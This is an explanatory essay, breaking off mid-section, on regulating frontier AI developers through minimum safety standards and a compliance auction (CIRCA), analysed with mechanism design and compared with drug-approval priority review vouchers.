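# Incentive-compatible regulation of frontier AI: minimum rules and the private value of deployment

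## What a minimum rule does to a developer's decision to deploy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments that regulate these models usually define which models are covered and then set a standard for them. Coverage often depends on how much computation was used to train the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four governing institutions, describes 10^26 floating-point operations as the threshold that has emerged for extra scrutiny. The standard might be a score on safety tests, a set of safeguards or a documented risk assessment. A minimum rule treats all models or developers that meet the standard the same way.

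The regulator writes the rule, but a company decides whether to build a model, how much to spend on making it safe and whether to release it. Regulation is incentive-compatible when following the rule is the company's best choice. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people and firms who pursue their own interests and know things that the rule-maker does not. Whether a minimum rule for frontier AI is incentive-compatible depends heavily on how much the developer earns by deploying its model, which the regulator does not control.

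### One developer, one model, one standard

Suppose a company has a model close to release, but a law bars release until the model meets a safety standard. The company's deployment value is what it stands to gain from deploying the model, such as subscriptions, fees from business customers and a lead over rivals, before subtracting the compliance cost. The compliance cost is what the company spends to meet the standard plus what it forgoes while the release is delayed.

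The regulator knows neither figure well. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which Google's internal data show that its newest Gemini model will generate 3 billion dollars. Economists call such knowledge private information because the company has it and the regulator does not. The company may gain by misreporting it.

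The company also has an outside option, which is the best it can do without submitting to the rule. It could drop the project, sell only in countries without the rule, or keep the model for its own staff.

Two conditions then decide whether the rule works on this company. The participation constraint holds if the company does at least as well under the rule as with its outside option. The incentive constraint holds if, once under the rule, it does at least as well by following it as by evading it. Write v for deployment value, p for the cost of meeting the standard and w for the worth of the outside option. Let q be the chance that the company manages to release a non-compliant model anyway, and f the expected penalty for trying, meaning the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Then:

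- Participation: v − p ≥ w
- Incentive: v − p ≥ qv − f

If a developer that evades the rule can always release its model (q = 1), v cancels from the incentive constraint, leaving f ≥ p. The expected penalty must then be at least the cost of compliance, however valuable the model is. If the regulator can block every non-compliant release (q = 0) and there is no fine, the condition becomes v ≥ p.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives the original definitions. A scheme is incentive-compatible if each participant's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to report private information truthfully. The participation constraint means that nobody ends up worse off by taking part. A safety regulator also wants the company to do the safety work, not just describe it accurately, and the theory extends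 to actions that nobody else can observe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies both ideas to licences for AI models, under the names obedience and feasibility. A provider whose model fails the requirement cannot expect to recover its entry fee from any licence on offer, so it does not apply, while a provider whose model meets the requirement expects to gain by applying. Neither condition physically prevents deployment, and both work only on a provider that weighs its expected gains and losses.

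### The threshold result

Bornstein and colleagues work out what happens when the regulator has full power to block release and the outside option is worth nothing. They reduce the company's decision to one number, b, the money it spends on making its model compliant. The company cannot get this money back if the regulator turns the model down. A function M converts each level of compliance into a cost, and more compliance always costs more, so a standard set at level ε has the price p = M(ε). The company's payoff is:

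- −b, if b is less than p
- v − b, if b is p or more

A company that spends nothing on safety work gets a payoff of zero. If it spends less than p, it loses that money because it still cannot release its model. Once its spending reaches p, it receives all of v, and every further dollar lowers its payoff. The company therefore only needs to compare spending zero with spending p, which yields v − p. It spends exactly p when v exceeds p and submits nothing otherwise.

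Bornstein and colleagues present this result, their Theorem 1, as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. The label adds little here, because no company's payoff depends on what its rivals do, so each can work out its best choice separately.

A developer's value from deployment, v, matters only in whether it exceeds p, the cost of meeting the standard. Suppose the standard would cost Google 1 billion dollars to meet. Google would spend that 1 billion whether deployment were worth 3 billion or 30 billion, because further safety work would add nothing to what the model earns after approval. Growth in the AI market therefore brings in more developers, but each of them does only the minimum. Bornstein and colleagues treat this as the main defect of minimum rules, and they design an auction that rewards developers for going further.

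For example, three developers might value deployment at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 when meeting the standard costs 0.5. The first would lose 0.1 by complying, so it does not submit a model. The other two each spend 0.5 to comply, which leaves them with 0.2 and 0.4. Two equally safe models reach the market.

| Cost of the standard | Who submits a model | Safety spending per model | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
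| 0.30 | 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | nobody | none | 0 |

As the standard rises, each released model gets safer, but fewer models are released, and total spending on safety first rises and then falls.

### How fast participation falls

With many developers, the threshold determines what share of them participate. Bornstein and colleagues scale all values to lie between 0 and 1 and draw each developer's total value V uniformly from that range. They treat a fraction λ of V, with λ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1/2, as the prize the developer could win in their auction. A plain minimum rule offers no prize, so a developer can gain only the deployment value v = (1 − λ)V, which averages 0.375.

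For a given λ, v exceeds p when V exceeds p/(1 − λ), and that has probability 1 − p/(1 − λ). Bornstein and colleagues approximate the resulting participation rate numerically and plot it, but the average over λ also has a simple closed form for any p up to 0.5:

share taking part = 1 − 2p ln 2

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so each extra 0.1 on the cost of the standard drives out about 14 in every 100 developers. About 65% take part at p = 0.25 and about 31% at p = 0.5. Above 0.5, some developers could not cover the cost even with the highest possible V, and the formula becomes 2(1 − p + p ln p), which gives about 7% at p = 0.75.

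These percentages describe an invented population and don't forecast how many real developers would participate. Bornstein and colleagues also try a Beta(2, 2) distribution, in which values of V cluster around the middle. The same averaging then gives participation of 1 − 6p² + 6p³, or about 72% at p = 0.25 and 25% at p = 0.5. Participation starts higher and drops faster than before because the rising standard passes through the range where values are concentrated. To predict how many developers a tougher standard would drive out, a regulator would have to know where their values of V cluster.

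A standard can, in a rough sense, be too high even for someone who cares only about how much developers spend on safety. Under the uniform distributions, average safety spending across all developers, including those that stay out of the market and spend nothing, is p(1 − 2p ln 2). This peaks when p is about 0.36, with half of the developers out of the market. Nobody should want to maximise safety spending for its own sake, though, because a model that never reaches the public needs no safeguards against public misuse.

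### Why the regulator cannot pick the best standard

A regulator who knew all three values in the example could improve on p = 0.5. Raising the cost to just under 0.7 would keep the same two developers and add almost 0.2 of safety spending to each model, but at 0.71 one of them would not deploy. The regulator does not know these values, and asking developers for them does not help if the answers affect the standard, because the developer that values deployment at 0.9 then has a strong incentive to claim it can barely afford 0.5.

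Environmental regulators have the same problem. According to the Nobel Prize's account of the 2007 Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences, companies often know more than the regulator about their profitability and the cost of cutting pollution. A company that claims high costs has to accept a low level of activity in return, since otherwise every company would claim high costs.

Private information can prevent mutually beneficial trades even when nobody has bad intentions. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives the example of a piano sale. The seller and the buyer each know only what the piano is worth to themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller asks for more than her value, and the buyer offers less than his. In the best outcome they can reach, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so they miss every sale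 with a smaller gain. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the three laureates, proved more generally in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible scheme that everyone is willing to join can reach a fully efficient outcome.

Compulsion gets around some of these results. The Academy describes a fully efficient scheme for funding public goods that works only if participation is mandatory, because some people would prefer not to join once they know their own circumstances. A government regulating frontier AI has only part of this power. It can require every company that releases a model to meet the standard, but it can hardly require a company to build and release one.

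Developers' costs differ and are as hard to observe as their deployment values. Bornstein and colleagues use a single price p for everyone. If each developer has its own price, the threshold result still holds for each one separately, but who deploys then depends on cost as well as value. A developer with a deployment value of 0.9 that would need to spend 1.0 to comply does not deploy, while one with a value of 0.4 that needs to spend only 0.2 does. The rule can therefore exclude the more valuable model because its developer has an awkward architecture or an inexperienced safety team.

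How much this matters for the largest companies is open to dispute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, and that an organisation's capacity to undergo scrutiny is likely to grow with its resources. If so, p is well below v for the leading developers, and a moderately tougher standard would drive few of them away. But once a model exists, the company has already spent the development money, so it compares p with v, not with the development cost. And p includes the cost of delay, which may be far more than that of testing and paperwork if the product has strong rivals.

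*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a formal model to estimate how much a regulator loses by committing to one constant rule before it knows how safety research works. The paper considers 13 possibilities. In ten of them, computing power spent on safety does nothing to make models more capable, and a fixed rule does nearly as well as an informed choice. When safety work also advances capability, the rule causes less delay and sacrifices fewer AI services, so a regulator that had known this would have required more safety. Knowing whether this spillover exists is worth more in the model than knowing how productive safety research is, because the spillover changes how much delay and loss of services the rule causes. The comparison assumes that the information is free and perfect, and doesn't address whether a real regulator could obtain it.

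Even perfect knowledge of v and p would leave a gap, because v counts only the developer's gains. If a released model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the loss. Liability law can shift some of that loss back to the developer if the developer can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are too poor to cover the damages they might owe, and considers other distortions more important. Safety research, for instance, has high upfront costs and large spillovers. A company that does it pays the full cost while its rivals share the results, so it has reason to do too little.

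### Which exits are a loss

Low participation is often not a failure. Let e be the effect of a compliant model on everyone except its developer, meaning what users gain beyond the price they pay, minus any remaining harm. Society gains from release if v + e exceeds p, but the developer releases if v alone exceeds p.

The developer in the earlier example gains 0.4 from deploying its model, but making the model safe costs 0.5, so it stays out. If the rest of the world would gain 0.05 from the model, its total value is 0.45, which is less than the cost, and staying out is the better outcome. If the rest of the world would gain 0.3, the total value is 0.7, and staying out wastes 0.2. In both cases, the regulator sees only that the company did not apply.

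The exit can also be a loss because the standard is stricter than this model warrants. Perhaps the model cannot do anything dangerous, and 0.1 of safety spending would have been enough. A uniform rule still requires 0.5, so a developer with a private surplus of 0.3 does not deploy. The opposite mistake occurs when a developer complies and deploys a model whose total value is less than the cost of compliance. Suppose the developer that values deployment at 0.7 meets the standard, but its model still does net harm of 0.3 to others. The total value is 0.4, below the cost of 0.5, yet the developer still deploys. A single standard p cannot prevent both mistakes for every developer when models differ in risk.

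### What the result takes for granted

Theorem 1 relies on generous assumptions, including that the regulator can stop any model that falls short of the minimum. If a developer can release without approval, it collects v without paying p, and the rule's effect then depends on detection and fines.

Bornstein and colleagues also assume that the regulator measures compliance correctly. It tests models on data drawn from the same distribution as the developer's own, so both expect the same score, and a single number can express the result. They leave a realistic testing protocol to future work, but suggest that developers provide access to the model or its internal weights, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating. If tests make errors, the single step in the developer's expected payoff becomes more gradual. A developer might then spend less than p and hope to pass, or spend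 more than p to make sure it passes.

Bornstein and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that more compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers to guess gender from photographs of faces and varied the share of training images that came from a racial minority, assuming that such images cost money to collect. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, the gap in error rates between racial groups fell steadily, from a score of 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the claim for one fairness measure on one kind of small model, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where some safety work might pay for itself by improving the product.

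Of the model's assumptions, an outside option of zero is probably the one that most overstates how well the rule works. If a developer with v = 0.7 has an alternative worth w = 0.3, such as sales abroad or internal use of the model without release, complying at a cost of p = 0.5 leaves it only 0.2. It therefore takes the alternative, even though v exceeds p. The threshold for complying rises from p to p + w. A government can try to reduce w. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest AI chips, and to the large amounts of computing power needed for frontier training, conditional on compliance. A company that cannot train the model without submitting to oversight has a much less valuable alternative to complying.

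### When a minimum also moves firms above it

In Theorem 1, v is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the standard or on the safety of other developers' models. Economists have long studied minimum quality standards in markets where the corresponding value depends on the standard, on competitors' quality, or on both. In those markets, a minimum can have effects that the threshold result rules out.

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Leland examined markets in which sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers do not. Buyers pay a price that reflects average quality. This price undervalues what the better sellers offer, so they have reason to leave, as Viscusi also observed in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978). Leland showed that this decline in quality is a general feature of such markets. A minimum standard removes the worst goods, which raises average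 quality and the price buyers will pay. In the terms used above, v rises with the standard, so a tougher rule may attract good developers as well as exclude bad ones.

Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best possible solution, and that an industry setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that quality problems are general in such markets but rejected the conclusion that these problems justify a licence requirement. Whether a minimum helps depends partly on suppliers' opportunity costs, meaning what they could earn elsewhere. Under one assumption about those costs, he found that the market does not generally supply too little quality.

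The economist Jonathan Berk makes a sharper objection (summarised in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). Prices in a market with some charlatans already reflect the risk of hiring one. A standard that forces the charlatans out also reduces competition, so the remaining sellers raise their prices. Among the three developers, the exit of the one worth 0.4 may likewise increase the deployment values of the other two, so an incumbent may welcome a standard for reasons unrelated to safety.

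A firm has reason to exceed the minimum only if its earnings depend on how its quality compares with its rivals'. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Ronnen (1991) studied firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price. Without regulation, one firm sells a better product than the other, and the gap in quality keeps price competition mild. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve, which narrows the gap and threatens to intensify price competition. The high-quality firm already met the standard, but it raises its own quality to restore some of the gap.

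Ronnen found that a minimum quality standard narrows the quality gap between firms, even after they respond to it, and lowers quality-adjusted prices. All consumers are better off than without regulation, and more of them buy. An appropriately chosen standard raises social welfare even if nobody outside the market benefits, and Ronnen considered the case stronger still for safety products, whose use also protects other people. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2011) attributes the welfare gain to the standard reducing two distortions. Unregulated firms provide too little quality because they choose it to suit the customer who is just undecided about buying, rather than the average customer. They also make their products too different from each other in order to avoid competing.

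Whether a minimum standard raises or lowers welfare can depend on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) kept the fixed cost of quality but had firms compete over how much to produce instead of price. A mildly restrictive minimum then unambiguously lowers total welfare. Pezzino extended the quantity model to three firms and found that the standard raises average quality but still lowers domestic welfare if all three firms are domestic. With foreign firms in the market, the effect on welfare may reverse. Frontier AI fits neither the price model nor the quantity model cleanly, because developers undercut each other on price, but a shortage of chips can also limit how much service they can sell.

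Ronnen's mechanism also requires that customers pay extra for higher quality, and this requirement matters more for AI. Customers will pay extra for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that does not leak its clients' data, and a developer that already leads on this may well extend its lead when a minimum forces its competitors to improve. But the bank has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. For that kind of safety, the developer's earnings stay flat above the minimum, as in Theorem 1, and a developer that considers only its earnings will spend p and no more.

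## An auction that rewards developers for exceeding the minimum

Under a plain minimum rule, developers gain nothing from safety work beyond the standard, so they do none. *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the paper that contains the threshold result, proposes adding a contest that rewards such work. Under this Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction (CIRCA), every model must still reach the minimum, but the regulator also gives a premium to developers whose models score higher than a rival's.

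*Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* first appeared online in October 2024 and was revised in May 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper on its 2026 site without specifying whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

### How the auction works

The regulator first announces the compliance threshold, the submission deadline, the date on which developers may deploy approved models, and the premium, which could be a tax credit or permission to deploy sooner. Each developer knows how much it values deployment and the premium, but not how much the others value them. It decides whether to enter and, if so, how much to spend on compliance before submitting its model.

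The regulator scores every model, rejects those below the threshold and pairs the rest at random. In each pair, the developer of the more compliant model receives the premium. Both developers may deploy, so they compete only for the premium.

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, not just the winner as in an ordinary auction. CIRCA is an all-pay auction because a developer's bid is the money it has already spent on making its model compliant, for example on safety training or better data. The developer cannot recover this money if the regulator rejects the model or a rival's model scores higher. The regulator sees only the models and does not collect the bids, since the money has gone to engineers, testers and data suppliers. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market* could suggest otherwise, because it describes companies submitting a monetary bid along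 with their models.

Random pairing makes the premium depend partly on luck. If the two most compliant models are paired, one of their developers gets no premium, while the developer of a mediocre model may win one against a worse model. Bornstein and colleagues offer two remedies. The regulator could repeat the draw many times and pay each developer a share of the premium equal to its share of wins. It could instead rank all the models and pay by rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the premium. With many entrants, neither remedy changes a developer's expected premium at a given level of spending, so a developer that cares only about its expected gain would spend the same.

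### The equilibrium

As before, v is a developer's deployment value and p is the cost of reaching the threshold. The premium is worth r to the developer. F(x) is the share of competing developers that value the premium at less than x, and f is the density of F.

Suppose that rivals who value the premium more also spend more, according to some rule β. A developer can then imitate any of them. If it spends β(x), the amount that a rival with premium value x would spend, it beats every rival whose value is below x and wins with probability F(x). Its expected payoff is:

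v + rF(x) − β(x)

Imitating a slightly keener rival raises the expected premium at the rate r f(x) and the cost at the rate β′(x). In equilibrium, the developer must have nothing to gain by imitating anyone else, so the two rates have to be equal at x = r:

β′(r) = r f(r)

A developer that places no value on the premium spends only p, which means β(0) = p. Adding up the slope from zero to r then gives the spending rule in Theorem 2:

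β(r) = p + ∫₀ʳ z f(z) dz = p + rF(r) − ∫₀ʳ F(z) dz

Under this rule, the net benefit of imitating a keener rival is (r − x) f(x). This is positive when x is below r and negative when x is above r, so β(r) is the developer's best choice.

The integral of z f(z) is the spending beyond the minimum. It equals the developer's chance of winning multiplied by the average premium value of the rivals it beats. Subtracting the spending from the developer's expected rewards leaves a gain of:

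v − p + ∫₀ʳ F(z) dz

A plain minimum rule would leave v − p, so the integral is what the contest adds for the developer.

As under the plain threshold, deployment value, v, affects whether a developer enters but not how much it spends after entering. Two entrants that value the premium equally spend the same amount, even if one earns ten times as much from deployment. Because deployment value does not motivate spending above the minimum, the auction adds the premium as a second reward, and any spending above the minimum depends on the premium's size.

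Corollary 1 applies the rule to the uniform distributions described earlier, in which a developer's total value V splits into a deployment value v = (1 − λ)V and a premium value r = λV. For premium values up to p/2, the share of rivals that a developer beats is:

F(r) = 2r ln(p)/(p − 1)

If p = 0.5 and a developer values the premium at 0.2 and deployment at 0.7, it wins with probability F(0.2), or about 0.555. Its expected premium is therefore 0.2 × 0.555, or about 0.111. Because F is linear in this range, the rivals it beats value the premium at 0.1 on average, so the developer spends 0.555 × 0.1, or about 0.055, beyond the minimum. In total, it spends about 0.555 and gains about 0.255, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 under the plain threshold.

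The regulator gives away an expected premium of 0.111. The developer spends half of it on extra safety and keeps the other half as profit.

### What the experiments tested

Bornstein and colleagues first tested whether their formulas describe an equilibrium. They ran 100,000 simulated trials with two developers, whose values they drew at random from the uniform or the Beta(2, 2) distribution. They then varied one developer's spending by up to 50% above or below what the formula prescribes. With p at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, that developer did best when it followed the formula. This is a good check on the algebra, but it cannot show that a real company would behave this way, because the simulation assumes that the rival follows the formula and that developers care only about money.

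In numerical evaluations of the formulas at different thresholds, the auction raises participation by up to 15% and compliance spending by up to 20% compared with the plain threshold.

The reported increase in spending depends on how tough the standard is. With uniform values, the paper's formula for average spending gives an increase of about 19% at p = 0.25, 12% at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 0.75. Spending beyond the minimum grows as the standard gets tougher, but more slowly than the standard itself, so the percentage increase falls. The reported gain in participation depends on which developers are counted. At p = 0.5, the share that enter rises from about 61% to 78% among developers whose total value V is at least 0.5, which is close to the reported gain. Among all developers, it rises from about 31% to 39%.

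Only their third experiment, the study of face classifiers described earlier, involves actual AI models. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different random seeds and tested on balanced data. On average, the racial gap in error rates narrowed with each increase in the minority share of the training images.

The total drop of about 13 points was spread unevenly. Raising the minority share from 5% to 10% contributed only 0.24 points, while raising it from 10% to 15% contributed 3.34. If spending on frontier safety has similarly uneven effects, a 20% increase could improve safety a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where the developer starts.

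Furong Huang, who leads the research team, told the University of Maryland that the work proves for the first time that "responsible AI can be incentivized mathematically". The proof covers spending by profit-maximising developers in a mathematical model. The experiments included no observations of frontier developers or regulators. The university's *Harnessing Market Forces* (2025) notes that a government would first have to set up a regulatory body and researchers would have to develop standard methods for evaluating model safety.

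### The same money without a contest

The comparison with the plain threshold favours the auction, because the auction hands out money (or something worth money) and the threshold does not. Almost any subsidy would attract more developers. A fairer test gives the regulator the same amount to spend in some other way, for instance as a flat payment to every developer whose model passes. For the developer in the worked case, the options are:

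| Rule | Safety spending | Expected payment | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum at 0.5, no payment | 0.500 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Minimum at 0.5, flat payment | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.311 |
| Auction with minimum at 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Minimum at 0.555, flat payment | 0.555 | 0.111 | 0.255 |

A flat payment alone makes entry more attractive than the auction does, since the developer keeps all of it, but it does not increase safety. If the regulator also raises the minimum to 0.555, the developer does the same safety work as in the auction and has the same gain.

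A similar result holds across all developers. If values are uniformly distributed and p = 0.5, about 39% of developers enter the auction, spending about 0.56 and receiving about 0.13 on average. With a minimum of 0.56 and a flat payment of 0.13, about 40% would enter, each spending 0.56, for roughly the same total cost. If the regulator kept the minimum at 0.5 and split the auction's total budget evenly among all who complied, about 46% would enter.

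So in the paper's model, the auction has no clear advantage over a stricter minimum combined with a subsidy. This assumes that the premium costs the regulator what it is worth to the developer, which is about right for a tax credit but may be wrong for faster approval. The auction does have one advantage that these averages don't capture. Raising the minimum too far drives developers out, whereas spending beyond the minimum in an auction is voluntary. A regulator with little idea of what developers could afford may therefore prefer to set a cautious minimum and use the auction to encourage further spending.

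How the auction divides its benefits also depends on the kind of premium it offers. The theorem requires that developers value the premium differently and keep their valuations private. That is plausible for an earlier release date but less so for a tax credit, which is worth much the same to every company that owes enough tax. If everyone values the premium at the same known amount r, no fixed level of spending below p + r is stable, because a rival could win by spending slightly more. In the symmetric equilibrium, each developer chooses its spending at random from the range p to p + r. Its average spending beyond the minimum and its average gain from the premium are both r/2, so it keeps v − p, as it would under the plain threshold.

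Developers would therefore put all of a cash premium into safety, which is better value than in the worked case, but the premium would attract no additional developers. The reported 15% increase in participation comes from the profit developers make on their private valuations, so a regulator shouldn't expect the same increase from a tax credit.

### Who the rivals are

To calculate how many rivals a developer beats, Corollary 1 assumes that every rival has a total value V of at least p. Developers with a lower V would stay out because even a guaranteed premium would not cover their costs, but many developers with a higher V would stay out too.

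A developer with a total value of V = 0.6 might get 0.36 from deployment and 0.24 from the premium. At p = 0.5, its deployment value falls 0.14 short of p. The contest adds only about 0.08, because the developer may lose and has to spend extra to have a good chance of winning. It therefore does not enter, but the formula still counts it as a competitor. The same is true of about 22% of the developers whose total value is at least 0.5.

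Corollary 1 therefore does not quite give an equilibrium of the auction it describes. The error is small in the worked case, where excluding the developers that don't enter lowers spending only from 0.555 to about 0.552, because on average they value the premium about as much as the others do. Theorem 2 still holds if F describes only the developers that enter, but that F would have to be worked out together with their entry decisions.

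### How large the premium has to be

No developer will spend more than the premium r on exceeding the minimum, because r is all it can win. The paper's example of a premium is a $10,000 tax credit. Google would not change its safety plans for that amount, which is about 0.0003% of the $3 billion in the Google example.

The percentages in the abstract come from simulations with far larger premiums, which average a quarter of a developer's total value. If deploying a model were worth $3 billion, a premium in that proportion would add $1 billion, for a total of $4 billion. Spending beyond the minimum shrinks in proportion to the premium, so if every premium were a hundredth as large, the average increase at p = 0.5 would be 0.12% instead of 12%.

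Taxpayers would be reluctant to pay a large technology company a billion dollars for being safer than a rival. Developers could fund the premiums through an entry fee, but this would remove much of the increase in participation. If the developer in the worked case paid a fee of 0.111, equal to its expected premium, its gain against the same rivals would fall to about 0.145, less than the 0.2 it would gain under the plain threshold.

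Faster approval looks more promising because its value grows with the model's earnings. If Google's 3 billion dollars arrived evenly over a year, releasing one month earlier would be worth 250 million dollars, and the regulator would not have to pay it in cash. But a fast track is only valuable if the ordinary track is slow. A regulator that creates this value by delaying other models lowers the deployment value of every model that loses the auction.

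A head start may also take customers from the losing developer. Suppose this reduces the loser's payoff by 0.1. Each developer then has more reason to win, so the developer in the worked case spends another 0.055 on safety. Its gain falls by the full 0.1 to about 0.155, again less than it would gain under the plain threshold. A premium of this kind could lead to safer models and fewer entrants.

### The voucher for faster drug review

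US drug regulation has used faster review as a reward since 2007. A company that wins approval for an eligible drug receives a priority review voucher, which obliges the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review another drug of the company's choosing in six months instead of the standard ten. The company can also sell the voucher, according to *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (2019). Faculty at Duke University proposed the idea in 2006 for neglected tropical diseases, which offer drug companies little profit. Congress authorised vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007, rare paediatric diseases in 2012 and medical countermeasures in 2016, according to Endpoints News' *Are priority review voucher programs stimulating drug development?*

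By the end of September 2019, the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, most of them for rare paediatric diseases. Companies had sold 17 and redeemed more than half of the total. Drug companies clearly valued the vouchers enough to buy them.

It is much less clear whether the vouchers led to more drugs. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Drug Development* (2020) that the few studies of the question had found little or no effect. But all seven developers its staff interviewed said the vouchers were a factor in their decisions. Research in the medical journal *JAMA* also found that the programme had done little to spur novel treatments for tropical and rare paediatric diseases, according to FDAnews' *Study*.

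The studies are better evidence than the interviews here, because companies that receive vouchers have an interest in keeping the programme, and a voucher can be a factor in a decision without changing it. But drugs take many years to develop, so early studies could have missed a slow effect. Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers* that GAO had earlier considered it too soon to judge the paediatric voucher, which was then three years old.

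The FDA wanted the vouchers to end. According to Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*, it cited the lack of evidence and the burden on its own staff, and suggested that a period of exclusive marketing rights might work better. Even when no money changes hands, faster review burdens the regulator, because its reviewers have to do the same work in less time. An AI regulator with a small staff of evaluators would face the same problem.

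Vouchers are an imperfect comparison for CIRCA. Every company with an eligible drug gets one without having to beat a rival, and the reward is for developing a neglected drug at all, not for making an approved one safer. This makes vouchers closer to the flat payment than to the contest. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a valuable premium changes behaviour, because they had a market price and produced little measurable effect. Like a voucher, a tradable fast track could be sold to the highest bidder, so it would be worth at least the market price to everyone. That would make it more like a cash premium, which attracts no new participants to the contest.

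### One score and one cost function

The auction needs a single number to rank models. Bornstein and colleagues suggest averaging expert assessments of several areas, including safety benchmarks, resistance to attacks on safeguards, user privacy, watermarking and preparedness for extreme risks. They point to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, as proof that such scoring is feasible.

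An average lets a developer offset a weakness in one area with strength in another. A company trying to win the premium will improve whichever area raises its score at the lowest cost, perhaps watermarking, even if the public would benefit far more from better protection against biological misuse. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends its money on the harder problem may lose to one that didn't. Separate minimums for the most serious risks would prevent the worst outcomes, but above those minimums developers would still have an incentive to choose the least expensive ways to raise their scores.

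According to an appendix to the paper, the auction also works with coarse grades, such as low, medium and high passes, because the regulator can still rank the models. Coarse grades do allow ranking, but they change the equilibrium. Spending that isn't enough to reach the next grade earns nothing, so developers will tend to stop at a grade boundary. The premium then works like a few extra thresholds, each with the same weakness as the original threshold.

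In the auction model, every developer also has the same cost function, so the one that spends more always has the more compliant AI model. Real developers differ in skill. Suppose two developers both value the premium at 0.2, but one can make any improvement at half the other's cost. The weaker developer will never spend more than 0.2 beyond the minimum. The stronger one can match the resulting improvement for 0.1 and has no reason to spend more. If the gap in skill is wide and well known, the weaker developer may not compete, and the stronger one can then win the premium with very little effort.

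### Few developers, meeting repeatedly

The equilibrium requires developers to choose their spending independently. This is less plausible in frontier AI, where a few companies know each other well, than in a crowded market. Two developers with a premium value of 0.2 each could agree to spend only the minimum and take turns adding a token amount to win. Each would gain an average of about 0.1 per auction from the premium, compared with 0.055 if they competed. The regulator would see two compliant models and a narrow win, which honest competition between similar companies might also produce.

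The auction could also discourage legitimate cooperation. Because the premium depends on beating a rival, a developer that publishes a useful safety technique lowers its own chance of winning. Under a plain minimum, it has much less to lose by sharing. The auction may increase each company's own safety research but slow the spread of the results, and the public could lose more from the slower spread than it gains from the additional research.

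In another appendix, Bornstein and colleagues extend the auction to repeated rounds. A developer may resubmit a model and win further premiums, but it can collect the deployment value only once. They find that the spending rule is the same as in a single auction. They also note that a developer in the middle of training has reason to submit early, because it loses nothing if it fails to win the premium. A regulator worried about repeated wins could limit the number of submissions or auctions.

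Their derivation treats earlier winnings as fixed and considers each round separately, so it leaves out planning ahead. The developer in the worked case could resubmit its model unchanged to a second auction with similar rivals and expect another 0.111 without any new safety work. A developer that foresaw this would spend more in the first round, because the same work could win twice. It would spend less if it expected the regulator to respond to high scores by raising the minimum for everyone. Which effect is stronger depends on what the regulator can credibly promise about future standards, and the model does not include such promises.

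The authors also acknowledge that the regulator and the developer may test a model on different data and get different scores. They suggest that developers share some or all of their data for the regulator to use in its tests. Alternatively, the regulator could collect its own data and check how far it differs from each developer's. If the difference is large, the regulator could collect more data or have developers share theirs.

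Sharing data would bring the two scores closer, but it would also show developers what is on the test. For dangerous capabilities it may not help at all, because the concern is how the model responds to determined attackers, whose methods may not appear in anyone's data. When scores are uncertain, a developer near the threshold risks losing its whole deployment value to a bad result, while one well above it risks only the premium. The paper leaves the formal treatment of differing data to future work.

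## Licences whose value depends on test evidence

The threshold rule and the auction both assume that the regulator can measure how compliant a model is, but in practice the regulator sees only how the model responds to a limited set of tests. A model that falls short of the standard will sometimes pass by luck, and its developer may knowingly submit it if approval is valuable enough. When tests are imperfect, a higher deployment value therefore attracts non-compliant developers as well as the compliant ones it attracted under the plain threshold.

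### The gamble in drug approval

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) works through this gamble for a drug company. A clinical trial costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes it 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator does not.

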